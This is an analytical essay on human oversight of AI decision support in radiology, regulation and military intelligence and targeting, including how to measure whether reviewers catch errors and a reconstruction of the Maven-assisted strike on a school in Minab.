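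The software reorders the worklist without human approval, so people can only supervise it and intervene if something looks wrong. A supervisor who sees half of all scans marked urgent can switch the list back to order of arrival. But she can't spot a bleed that the software missed and placed near the bottom, because nobody has opened that scan yet. Automated insulin delivery for people with type 1 diabetes, another of Gaube and colleagues' examples, depends even more on supervision. The pump adjusts the background dose all night. The wearer can override or suspend it at any time, but an alarm has to wake them first. The pump and the alarm both rely on the glucose sensor, so a faulty sensor can cause errors in both. People are also bad at staying alert through long periods when nothing happens.

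Senior radiologists and safety staff can review the software's overall performance, for example every month. If the new scanner produces 300 scans with bleeds in a year, the software will miss about 60 of them instead of 30, which is too large a difference to be due to chance. The reviewers can then have the software retrained or stop using it on that scanner. These reviews come too late for patients whose bleeds went unnoticed in the meantime, and a rare but disastrous error may hardly change the averages.

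Gaube and colleagues call oversight of individual outputs "real-time" and the review of many outputs "systemic." They add compliance oversight, in which officials check that the hospital follows the law and its contracts, for example that it uses the software only for its approved purpose. Each layer depends on information from the others. A radiologist who ignores a wrong mark from the software and writes a correct report protects that patient, but the error will be counted in the monthly review only if somebody recorded it.

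### The conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold. The overseer must be able to change the system's behaviour or its effects (causal power) and must know enough to recognise a risk and what would reduce it (epistemic access). The overseer must also be able to choose an action and carry it out (self-control), and must want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). The table applies these conditions to a radiologist who reads head scans at night.

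| Condition | What she needs | How she could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Authority to change the report and call a neurosurgeon | A missed bleed stays low on the worklist until it is too late for the best treatment |
| Access to relevant information | The patient's history, earlier scans and knowledge of where the software tends to fail | A scan never reached the software, and she takes the absence of a mark as reassuring |
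| Self-control | Enough rest and quiet to keep her attention on the scan | She has been working for ten hours and the phone keeps ringing |
| Fitting intentions | Willingness to look for the software's errors even if this slows her down | The hospital judges her by how many reports she finishes |

Gaube and colleagues break the task down further. The overseer must have access to evidence of an error, notice it, and interpret it correctly. They then need the authority and skill to act, and a feasible action to take. A failure at any of these five steps can let the error through. Even if each step succeeded 90% of the time, given that the previous ones had, the radiologist would stop only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the software's errors.

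The same person often uses the system and oversees it, which can create a conflict. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must pick the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. If correcting it means inviting people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason not to correct it. A radiologist has a similar conflict when she has to finish her worklist and also question the tool that helps her finish it.

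These conditions can help explain why a proposed arrangement would fail, but they can't show that it will work, because they don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough. Sterz and colleagues say this vagueness is deliberate, since the amount needed depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that staff can disregard the ranking and report problems.

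### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms from around the world. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, and others require officials to keep their discretion. According to Green, these policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

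Green argues that people often cannot oversee algorithms effectively. Experiments with radiologists and physicians showed that experts follow wrong advice and reject right advice, and that neither explanations nor training reliably prevents this. Working conditions can make this worse. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes his comments on how Google bans Gmail accounts, in which he points out that the human overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule. Overrides can also add errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of pretrial risk scores in which judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for White ones, which widened the racial gap in jailing. Critics cited by Sterz and colleagues also find it odd that organisations often buy such software because they expect it to outperform their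 staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

Green also argues that requiring human oversight gives a false sense of security if people can't provide it. An agency can answer objections to a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. The requirement then helps to legitimise a system that the agency might otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

Finally, the requirement lets the agency and the vendor blame the frontline worker when a decision turns out badly, although that worker neither built nor chose the system. Gaube and colleagues cite work by M. C. Elish on "moral crumple zones", in which a human operator absorbs the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

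Sterz and colleagues' account helps to show when such blame is unfair. In their view, someone is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have the power to intervene, enough knowledge and self-control. A caseworker with 30 seconds per file and no access to the underlying records lacks at least one of these. Overseers seem to feel this themselves. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. The experiment does not show whether other people would blame them less.

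Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than letting algorithms decide alone. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification was approved.

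The claim about legitimacy is harder to establish than the claim about human ability because it depends on what agencies would do without the oversight requirement. Some would give up a bad algorithm, but others might run it with no human check, in which case weak oversight would be better than none. Evidence that people miss errors cannot show which response is more common.

### Replies to Green

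Human overseers catch some errors. In Allegheny County, child-welfare screeners' decisions matched the correct risk scores better than the faulty scores shown on their screens. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human mistakes. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. A reviewer may therefore be good at catching one kind of error and poor at catching another. Allegheny's screeners also had the correct records in front of them, which many overseers do not. Their success supports giving overseers better information, but it doesn't show that any human check will work.

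Another reply is that oversight fails because the job is badly designed. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of experts in computer science and psychology to check an AI's grading of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the kinds of answer the AI graded badly or concentrating on borderline grades. They wanted clear responsibilities, an understanding of how the AI reached its grades, a contribution that mattered, and contact with other reviewers.

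Faas and colleagues combined these findings with research on job satisfaction to produce twelve recommendations for the design of oversight software. The recommendations are sensible and address motivation, which discussions of explanations and confidence scores usually leave out. But the workshops ended with designs on paper, which can't show whether reviewers would catch more errors. Concentrating on borderline cases also leaves unchecked the errors a model makes with high confidence.

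Software can also narrow the person's task. Sterz and colleagues describe a method based on conformal prediction, in which the software decides alone if its set of possible answers contains only one, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from the set. But this restriction limits their power to intervene. If the sets contain the right answer 90% of the time, in one case in ten the person cannot choose it, even if it is obvious.

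All these replies are compatible with Green's demand for evidence. Whether a particular arrangement works is something an agency or a hospital can measure.

### Measuring oversight

The reviewers and the system have to be tested together, because two systems with similar accuracy can need quite different numbers of reviewers. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 750 audits of patient records, in which an AI had to answer questions such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. The method chooses the cheapest rule for sending cases to a human that reaches a target accuracy, then tests that rule on new cases. GPT-5.4 alone was right in 72.8% of audits and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, but to reach a target of 76%, humans had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which has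 a commercial interest in such evaluations, and the 76% target would still leave almost a quarter of the audits wrong.

A hospital also needs to know how many of the system's errors its reviewers catch. It can find out by mixing in test cases where the correct answer is known and the system's output is wrong. Reviewers should know that the hospital does this, but not which cases are tests. Old scans are safest, because nobody will treat a patient on the basis of the report.

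Suppose the hospital plants 60 errors and reviewers catch 45, or 75%. The 95% confidence interval is about 63% to 84%. If the system errs in 500 of 10,000 real cases, reviewers would miss about 125 of those errors at that rate, or between about 80 and 185 given the confidence interval.

This calculation assumes that planted errors resemble real ones, which is often doubtful. Suppose 42 of the 60 planted errors were obvious and 18 were subtle, and reviewers caught 38 of the obvious ones and seven of the subtle ones. If 70% of the system's real errors are subtle, reviewers will catch only about 54% of them all, and about 228 will get through instead of 125. The confidence interval accounts only for chance, so it does not cover this problem. The best source of planted errors is therefore the system's own past mistakes, although these are a biased sample because they include only mistakes that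 somebody discovered.

Planting too many errors also distorts the result, because reviewers will be more suspicious when every second output is wrong than when every twentieth is. Adding 60 errors to 10,000 cases raises the share of wrong outputs only from 5% to about 5.6%, so it should barely change how reviewers behave.

Override rates are easier to collect but mean little by themselves. In the table, two reviewers each override the system in 600 of the 10,000 cases. For simplicity, each case has only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong output always corrects it.

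| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 375 | 100 |
| Right outputs overridden | 225 | 500 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 125 | 400 |
| Final errors | 350 | 900 |

Reviewers A and B both have an override rate of 6%, but A reduces errors from 500 to 350, while B increases them to 900. To find out which reviewer is reducing errors, the hospital has to check which overrides were right, for example by having a second radiologist read those scans without seeing the first report.

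The hospital also has to check accepted outputs, because those contain the errors that reviewers missed. This takes much more work, since only about 1.3% of the outputs that Reviewer A accepts are wrong. A random sample of 200 would contain two or three errors, too few for a reliable estimate. Planting errors is more efficient because the hospital already knows where they are.

A short time per case can show that a review did not happen. If a proper check takes four minutes, a reviewer can do 105 in a seven-hour day. A reviewer who has to get through 300 has 84 seconds for each, and training will not make that enough. Long times are less informative, because a scan may stay open on the screen while the reviewer answers the phone. A hospital that set a minimum time would mostly encourage reviewers to leave scans open without looking at them.

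### What US and EU rules require

Under the FDA's guidance on decision support, software must meet four conditions to avoid regulation as a device. It must let clinicians independently review the basis of its recommendations, work with medical information of the kind clinicians normally use, and support the decisions of health professionals rather than patients. It must also not analyse medical images or signals.

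To make such a review possible, the guidance recommends explaining in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in testing. The software that reads head scans fails the condition on images, so it is a device even if the radiologist can easily check its marks.

The FDA's test depends on whether clinicians can review the software's recommendations, so the software's legal status does not change if they never do. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the test covers access to information. It also partly covers the time needed to use that information, because software for urgent decisions fails the test. It does not measure how many errors clinicians catch.

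The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which supplies a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system operates.

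Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in these articles, but they point out some gaps. Article 14's list includes the system's output but not its input, although the zeros in Allegheny County's data show why overseers may need to see both. It mentions automation bias but not fatigue or lack of motivation. The Act contains little that directly addresses overseers' intentions, and it sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. Technical standards may add some detail, but courts will have to decide what counts as effective oversight. A hospital that had measured its reviewers' performance could give a court concrete evidence.

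The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever operates them. A system built for an army comes under the Act if somebody uses it for civilian purposes, such as policing. Requirements for purely military uses must come from other sources, such as national law, the law of armed conflict or the Pentagon's rules on human judgement.

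## Testing decision support for military intelligence

A hospital can measure how many of a system's errors its reviewers catch by planting old cases whose answers it knows. It has plenty of these cases, because a missed bleed in the brain usually becomes apparent within days. A military intelligence agency has far fewer. If an analyst and the software both overlook a hidden missile launcher, the analyst and the people testing the software may never find out.

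### Five tasks and when the truth comes out

Intelligence analysts try to work out what an opponent has, where it is and what the opponent will do with it. Software can help with several parts of this work, which differ in how soon anyone learns the right answer.

| Task | What the software produces | When someone learns the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects in imagery | A mark on a possible vehicle or ship | Within hours or days if a sharper image or a patrol follows, otherwise often never |
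| Sorting and translating reports | A priority, or a text in the analyst's language | The same day if a linguist checks the translation, but seldom for reports sorted to the bottom |
| Linking entities | A claim that two names, phones or vehicles belong together | After months or years, through an arrest or a captured document, or never |
| Warning | A probability of attack within some period | At the end of the period, unless the warning itself changed what happened |
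| Drafting assessments | Paragraphs of judgements with references | At once for whether the references support the text, but after decades or never for an opponent's intentions |

Detection has the clearest right answers. The Pentagon's Maven software, for example, finds and labels objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published on 14 October 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Developers of such software can create images with known answers by parking vehicles in a field and photographing them from the air. But these are usually their own side's vehicles, and nobody's life depends on hiding them.

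Translation is also fairly easy to check. Sorting is harder to check because its worst errors are important reports that it discards and nobody reads. An agency can have an analyst read 100 discarded reports each day, but if one in 1,000 mattered, the analyst would find one only about every ten days.

When a system warns of an attack that never comes, the warning may have been a false alarm, or the opponent may have seen the defenders mobilise and called the attack off. A sepsis alert that leads to successful treatment can also look like a false alarm, but a hospital can withhold some alerts at random and compare outcomes. No government would ignore a random half of its attack warnings, and it receives too few for the comparison to be informative anyway.

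### Why validation is harder than in medicine

When analysts do learn the truth, it is mostly about cases that somebody already suspected. Suppose a system marks 50 possible launchers, and follow-up confirms 40 of them. Its PPV is 80%. Its sensitivity could be 80% if it missed ten launchers, or 20% if it missed 160, and nobody can tell which by following up only the marked sites. A hospital that biopsies only suspicious patients has the same problem, but patients with a missed cancer eventually fall ill and come back.

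Secrecy also keeps some outcomes from the developer. The people who know that a link between two phones was wrong may work for another agency and may not be allowed to tell the developer. A developer who receives only a count of errors cannot work out what caused them.

Opponents can also manipulate the system's inputs. Unlike a disease, an army that expects image-recognition software can cover its launchers, move them under cloud or build decoys. Suppose a detector marks 95% of launchers and 95% of convincing decoys. If the opponent has ten launchers and puts out 90 decoys, only one in ten of these detections is a real launcher, although the detector's sensitivity is still 95%. A test on undisguised vehicles would not reveal this problem.

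Testers can use a red team, a group of people who try to fool the system. If the red team fails, that shows only that these people found no weakness with the time and material they had. An opponent with a year and a captured copy of the software might still find one. A system's success in the field also makes its old test results less reliable. If a detector is good at finding launchers near roads, the launchers that survive will mostly be elsewhere, so the sensitivity measured last month will overstate next month's.

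Conditions in a new war differ from those in the training data even without deception. The terrain, weather, sensors and opponent's equipment may all be unfamiliar. A large set of images provides little evidence about new conditions if the images come from only a few places. If testers have 1,000 images from ten campaigns, and the correlation between errors within a campaign is 0.05, the images are equivalent to about 170 independent ones by the formula for trials that randomize clinicians. A million images from the same ten campaigns would be equivalent to no more than about 200.

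### Rare targets

Suppose software searches a million small squares of satellite imagery, and one in 10,000 contains a launcher. Its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 99%, which would be excellent in most medical studies. The software marks 95 of the 100 launchers and about 9,999 of the 999,900 empty squares. Its PPV is 95 in 10,094, or 0.94%, so an analyst has to look at roughly 106 marks to find one launcher. At 30 seconds each, checking all 10,094 marks takes 84 hours.

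The software may still be worth having. It has narrowed the search from a million squares to about 10,000, and missing a launcher may be so dangerous that it is worth checking 105 false marks to find one. But a mark with a PPV below 1% justifies only another look at the square.

Searching where launchers are more common would raise the PPV. If analysts can pick areas in which one square in 100 contains a launcher, the PPV rises to 49%. But the software would then no longer search the places where nobody expects a launcher, which is where a clever opponent would put one.

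Another way is to check each mark with a second sensor, such as radar. If the second sensor is just as accurate and makes unrelated errors, 47% of the launchers that both report are real. But a decoy with the right shape and a metal skin can fool both, so their errors may be related.

For the original search with one sensor to reach a PPV of 50%, specificity would have to be about 99.99%. Confirming a specificity that high takes a lot of data. Even if the software marked nothing in 30,000 empty squares, testers could only just conclude, with 95% confidence, that it raises fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 empty squares. They would also have to be sure that all 30,000 were empty.

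### How analysts state probabilities

In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had helped produce it, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. A State Department official told Kent that he had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, he proposed tying such words to numbers, with "probable" at about 75% and "almost certain" at about 93%.

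Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets standards for US analysts, now does something similar.

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

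The directive keeps probability separate from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. An analyst may judge an attack unlikely but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on one informant. To avoid confusion, the directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

The ranges are wide. "Likely" covers both 56% and 79%, although the odds at 79% are three times those at 56%. The scale also works poorly for rare events. A mark from the launcher detector means a 0.94% chance of a launcher, which falls just below the lowest range even though the mark has made a launcher 94 times as probable.

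In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared the probabilities analysts gave in 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what later happened. The analysts were well calibrated and very good at separating events that occurred from events that did not. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling the two apart. Most of the remaining miscalibration was underconfidence, which was worse for harder forecasts and for those that mattered more to policy. This may be because analysts who are blamed more for a confident mistake than for a vague success have good reason to hedge.

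Underconfidence is easy to correct if it is consistent, and Mandel and Barnes found that recalibrating the forecasts substantially reduced it.

These results set a high standard for a model, especially since language models tend to be overconfident on hard questions. But they cover only forecasts whose outcomes could be determined. Surprise attacks are also so rare that good calibration over 1,514 forecasts is almost no evidence that an agency can foresee one.

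### What a model's probability adds

A model's probability helps an analyst only if it reflects evidence that the analyst has not already counted. It may well do so, since a model can go through thousands of reports that no analyst has time to open. It may also start from how often such events happen, which people tend to neglect when they read a vivid report.

Suppose a certain kind of event happens half the time, and an analyst and a model, both calibrated, each give a particular event a 70% chance. If their evidence is independent given the outcome, their odds of 7 to 3 multiply to 49 to 9, or about 84%. If both estimates are based only on the same informant's report, the probability is still 70%, because the model's agreement adds no information.

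The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment counted shared evidence twice, even though they knew that the AI had read the same X-ray. Intelligence analysts may not know that their evidence is shared, because one report can reach them through a partner agency, a summary and a newspaper, and look like three sources. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, almost everything US agencies believed about mobile biological-weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. A model that treated each report of his story as independent evidence would have become more confident with each one.

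Showing the sources behind a model's probability reveals some overlap between them, but not when two reports conceal a common origin. An agency can also delete an informant's reports, along with everything known to derive from them, and run the model again. If the probability falls from 70% back to 50%, no other evidence was raising it. It also helps to record the analyst's own estimate before showing the model's, because an analyst who has already seen the model's figure cannot independently confirm it.

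### Four published evaluations

CADET, a planning tool for the US Army, turned a commander's outline of an operation into a detailed schedule of which unit does what and when. In the early 2000s, its developers ran it on five planning problems for which staff officers had already written schedules. They put all the schedules into the same format so that the nine officers who graded them could not see which came from software. The two sets received similar grades. The staff had spent about 16 person-hours on each schedule, while CADET took less than half an hour, including light editing by a retired officer.

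Disguising the authorship was a strength, because graders who know a plan came from a computer may mark it up or down for that reason. But five problems and nine graders are too few to establish that the two kinds of plan are equally good, and the editing means the officers graded the combined work of a tool and a person. They also judged only whether a plan looked sound. Nobody carried out the plans, and an opponent might have exploited a flaw that all nine missed.

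CADET's developers did not study how officers use its advice. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) reports two sets of controlled experiments on how people use AI recommendations, which Hood ran as a research fellow at the National Intelligence University, part of the US intelligence community. In the first set, people who did not consider themselves experts accepted an AI's recommendations more often when the format changed from one recommendation to the next. In the second, experienced professionals were more accurate when recommendations came with more explanation. Letting them choose how much explanation to see also improved their accuracy, whichever level they chose, and reduced their dislike of the AI.

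That is more encouraging than the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which explanations had no significant effect on average. Having a choice may have made the professionals pay more attention, since Hood found that it also increased their engagement with the task. Participants who received more explanation said that they relied on the AI more, but their decisions did not show this. An agency that only asks its analysts how much they rely on a system could therefore misjudge their actual reliance.

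The first set of experiments is harder to interpret, because accepting more recommendations is good only if they were right. Hood also needed tasks with known answers to score accuracy, so the experiments cannot show how analysts treat advice that nobody can ever check.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests nine language models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. The models are asked what to do, and a rubric is used to score the tactical quality of each answer on the choice of target, the use of resources, the timing and the protection of one's own forces. The test also measures the share of legal constraints that each model respects in dilemmas such as a military target beside a protected building. Small models that could run on field equipment broke the law in close to 70% of cases. The best commercial models did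 much better, and reasoning step by step before answering reduced violations.

The scenarios have some advantages over invented ones. Two experts in military law annotated each scenario, and the researchers discarded any that a model seemed to have memorised. They could apply their more rigorous check only to open models, because it needs data that is not available for commercial ones. They also removed between 20% and 80% of the tactical information, or added contradictory reports from sources that seemed credible. This goes some way towards testing how models handle deception, but a real opponent would choose which information to hide and which false reports to plant.

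The outcome of a battle does not show what would have happened if the commander had followed the model, so the tactical scores rest on opinion, as CADET's did. Expert opinion is a more natural standard for the legal questions, because whether an attack would be lawful is a matter of legal judgement. Models did some of the grading, and the researchers compared their grades with those of legal experts on 27 scenarios. This check was sensible, because model graders of medical answers differ considerably from one another, but 27 scenarios is a small sample. If the graders matched the experts on 25 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their agreement would still run from 77% to 98%.

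Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an assistant and tested it at the Brazilian Air Force. It runs without an internet connection because analysts may not send secret material over outside networks. It searches technical manuals for relevant passages, and a language model answers from those passages and cites them. Four image analysts took a ten-question multiple-choice test on a manual for identifying radars and other electronic targets, which they could consult during the test. The analysts and the assistant both scored eight out of ten, but the analysts took 26.5 minutes on average and the assistant took 7.1.

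This shows very little about decision support, because none of the analysts used the assistant. The ten questions covered radio waves and antennas, which an analyst has to understand, but not the job of finding a radar in a photograph. Even if they were a random sample of everything the manual covers, a score of eight out of ten would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 49% to 94%. The researchers also tested three language models with two kinds of prompt each, and with so few questions the best of six results will tend to look better than it is. An analyst would still have to check the assistant's answers against the manual, which would reduce the time saved.

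Dantas and colleagues call the study a pilot and do not claim that the assistant is effective in operations. The study is mainly useful as a baseline. The analysts also wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and rated the mental demand at six out of seven, and a planned follow-up will compare such work with and without the assistant. User feedback will complicate that comparison, because when a user rejects an answer and leaves a comment, the assistant adds the comment to its instructions for later questions. The system that analysts use may therefore behave differently from the one that researchers tested earlier.

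### CSET's framework for commanders

With so little direct evidence, a commander has to judge whether a system suits the task. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes a framework for this judgment based on scope, data, and human-machine interaction.

Scope concerns what the system is for. A system may fail in a setting unlike the one it was trained for, and a flexible system with no defined use encourages people to ask it anything. CSET also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can compute where a missile will land from its speed and direction, but an enemy commander's next move is partly unknowable, so a precise probability for it may suggest more certainty than any method could provide.

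The data may be poor, skewed or scarce. They are skewed when most come from places with good sensors, or when the enemy has planted some. They are scarce because there have been few wars of any one kind. CSET suggests that traditional analysis may be more valuable in these cases, because it can draw on a richer understanding of the situation.

The third part treats the people and the software as a single system, whose limits include automation bias, false information that a language model states confidently, and the organisation's habits. A headquarters that finds its software easy to use may start to rush decisions or assign fewer staff to them, believing that the software makes up for the lost time or people.

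CSET recommends that commanders decide in advance when and where their forces may use a system, that operators pass an examination if lethal operations are involved, and that units go through regular certification. Each unit would also have an officer who records the system's flaws and its users' mistakes. A unit could adopt most of these measures without waiting for better evidence. But certification requires some measure of performance, which is easy to get for translation and nearly impossible to get for predictions of an enemy's intentions.

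### The GAO review of October 2026

A 2021 Pentagon memorandum set out six tenets of "Responsible AI", including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. A 2022 plan divided the work of applying them into 64 lines of effort, and GAO examined the department's progress. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 were still incomplete in April 2026.

GAO also surveyed officials from ten parts of the department, each about one AI project. The projects included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and supporting tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10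 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that the other seven expected monitoring and the survey ran from June to August 2025.

The ten projects are a small part of the 378 that the department had reported by February 2026, and GAO cautions against generalizing from them to the rest. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, a result of three out of ten would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, which may be why their officials did not yet know about monitoring.

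Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, and four said theirs had not. Those four teams may have looked less hard for risks, so their projects are not necessarily safer. A questionnaire like this records what officials plan and believe, so it can't show whether a system finds the right targets, or whether the seven projects that expect monitoring will have any outcomes to monitor.

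Military Times reports that the Responsible AI Division, the office that is supposed to help with this work, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the others while the Pentagon reorganised it. The working council it uses to coordinate with the rest of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and the department agreed to both.

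The department's January 2026 strategy prioritizes speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argues that moving too slowly is a greater risk to national security than imperfect AI. That could be true of report-translation software, whose errors a linguist can find the same day, but it is harder to defend for a system whose errors may stay hidden until a war. The strategy also directs the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect its missions. This would be more informative than counting completed lines of effort, at least for tasks where someone eventually learns what was true.

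## Decision support in military targeting

A strike on the wrong building is one of the few intelligence errors that can be discovered within hours. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. US records still listed the site as a naval facility, and military staff had used Palantir's Maven Smart System to process it as a target. People familiar with the strike disagree about how much the software contributed.

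### From intelligence record to approved target

US joint doctrine separates deliberate targeting, which deals with targets known well in advance, from dynamic targeting, which deals with those that turn up during operations. A deliberate target starts as an intelligence database record of a site's location and function. Analysts develop the record into a target by collecting images and reports, describing what the site does for the enemy and choosing the points to hit. Intelligence staff then vet the target by checking that the intelligence behind it is accurate. Lawyers and operations staff validate it, which in targeting means checking that a strike would be lawful and serve the commander's aims. Planners choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians nearby, and a commander approves the final list. Protected places such as schools and hospitals are on a separate no-strike list.

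Targets should also get a late check. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes how reviewers look over the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they would normally ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images from different dates.

This sequence has many reviewers, but most of them can depend on the same record. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to an enemy navy will conclude that it is a lawful target. If five reviewers each had an independent 80% chance of noticing a wrong record, the error would get past all of them about once in 3,000 times. But if all five read the same database entry and nobody looks at a new image, they may catch no more errors than one reviewer would.

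### Where Maven enters and how widely it is used

Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, places Maven between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review. The software combines more than 150 data sources. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes a display with yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and a tool that proposes which weapon to use on each target. According to Albergotti, Maven can also suggest targets and rank ways of striking them, and it uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. These are different kinds of decision support, so an accuracy figure for one would not show how accurate the others are.

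Officials have published many figures about Maven's use.

| Figure | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20,000 active users | May 2025 | Users across more than 35 military tools |
| More than 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours | From 28 February 2026 | Targets that officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb |
| 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour | March 2026 | What the software can generate, according to the head of the agency that ran it |
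| 5,500 Marines in one month | Summer 2026 | Users in one service |
| About 6 million pages a day | October 2026 | Text processed for intelligence and operations |

The Iran, Marine and page figures come from Terrill (2026), *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, which also reports that a licence agreement of 1 October opened Maven to every Marine command, including the reserves. Tom's Hardware gave 20,000 users as a current figure in March 2026, but Today Headline's *Pentagon boosts budget for Palantir’s AI software in major expansion* had reported the same number in May 2025, so it was probably higher by March 2026. The Today Headline article also quotes the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, on the Army's hope that units could make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss, an aim that generating 1,000 recommendations an hour does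 not fulfil.

None of these figures measures accuracy. They also do not show how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many people work in parallel and some targets had been on file for years.

Published accuracy figures are few and old. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had tested Maven in exercises, correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time. Maven was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. These percentages do not separate missed tanks from false marks, and the software has changed since. They also measure only how well objects are recognised in images, and even perfect tank detection would not have revealed that a naval building had become a school.

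An Air Force experiment from the same period shows that test results can be misleading. Major General Daniel Simpson said in 2021 that a target-recognition program, separate from Maven, had seemed to do well on images of a single missile taken from one angle. On images of several missiles from another angle, it was right perhaps 25% of the time while still reporting about 90% confidence. The failure combined distribution shift with poor calibration, and an analyst who trusted the program's stated confidence would have been badly misled.

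### How a school became a target

The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Satellite images from 2013 show the two together. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school operated openly, and Albergotti cites a Reuters finding that it appeared in Iranian business listings.

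A US intelligence analyst recorded the changes at the site in 2019, according to an earlier Bloomberg report (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). The analyst's tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and nobody passed the remark to commanders. Other analysts reviewed the same building several more times without updating the database.

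In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard was a high priority. Staff at Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, entered the Minab site into Maven with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. Assembling such lists and assessing how the targets served the operation's aims had previously taken hours. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. That figure covers preparing the lists, so it doesn't show how long each target was scrutinized.

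Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials who described the investigation could not explain why the staff expected this. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site either.

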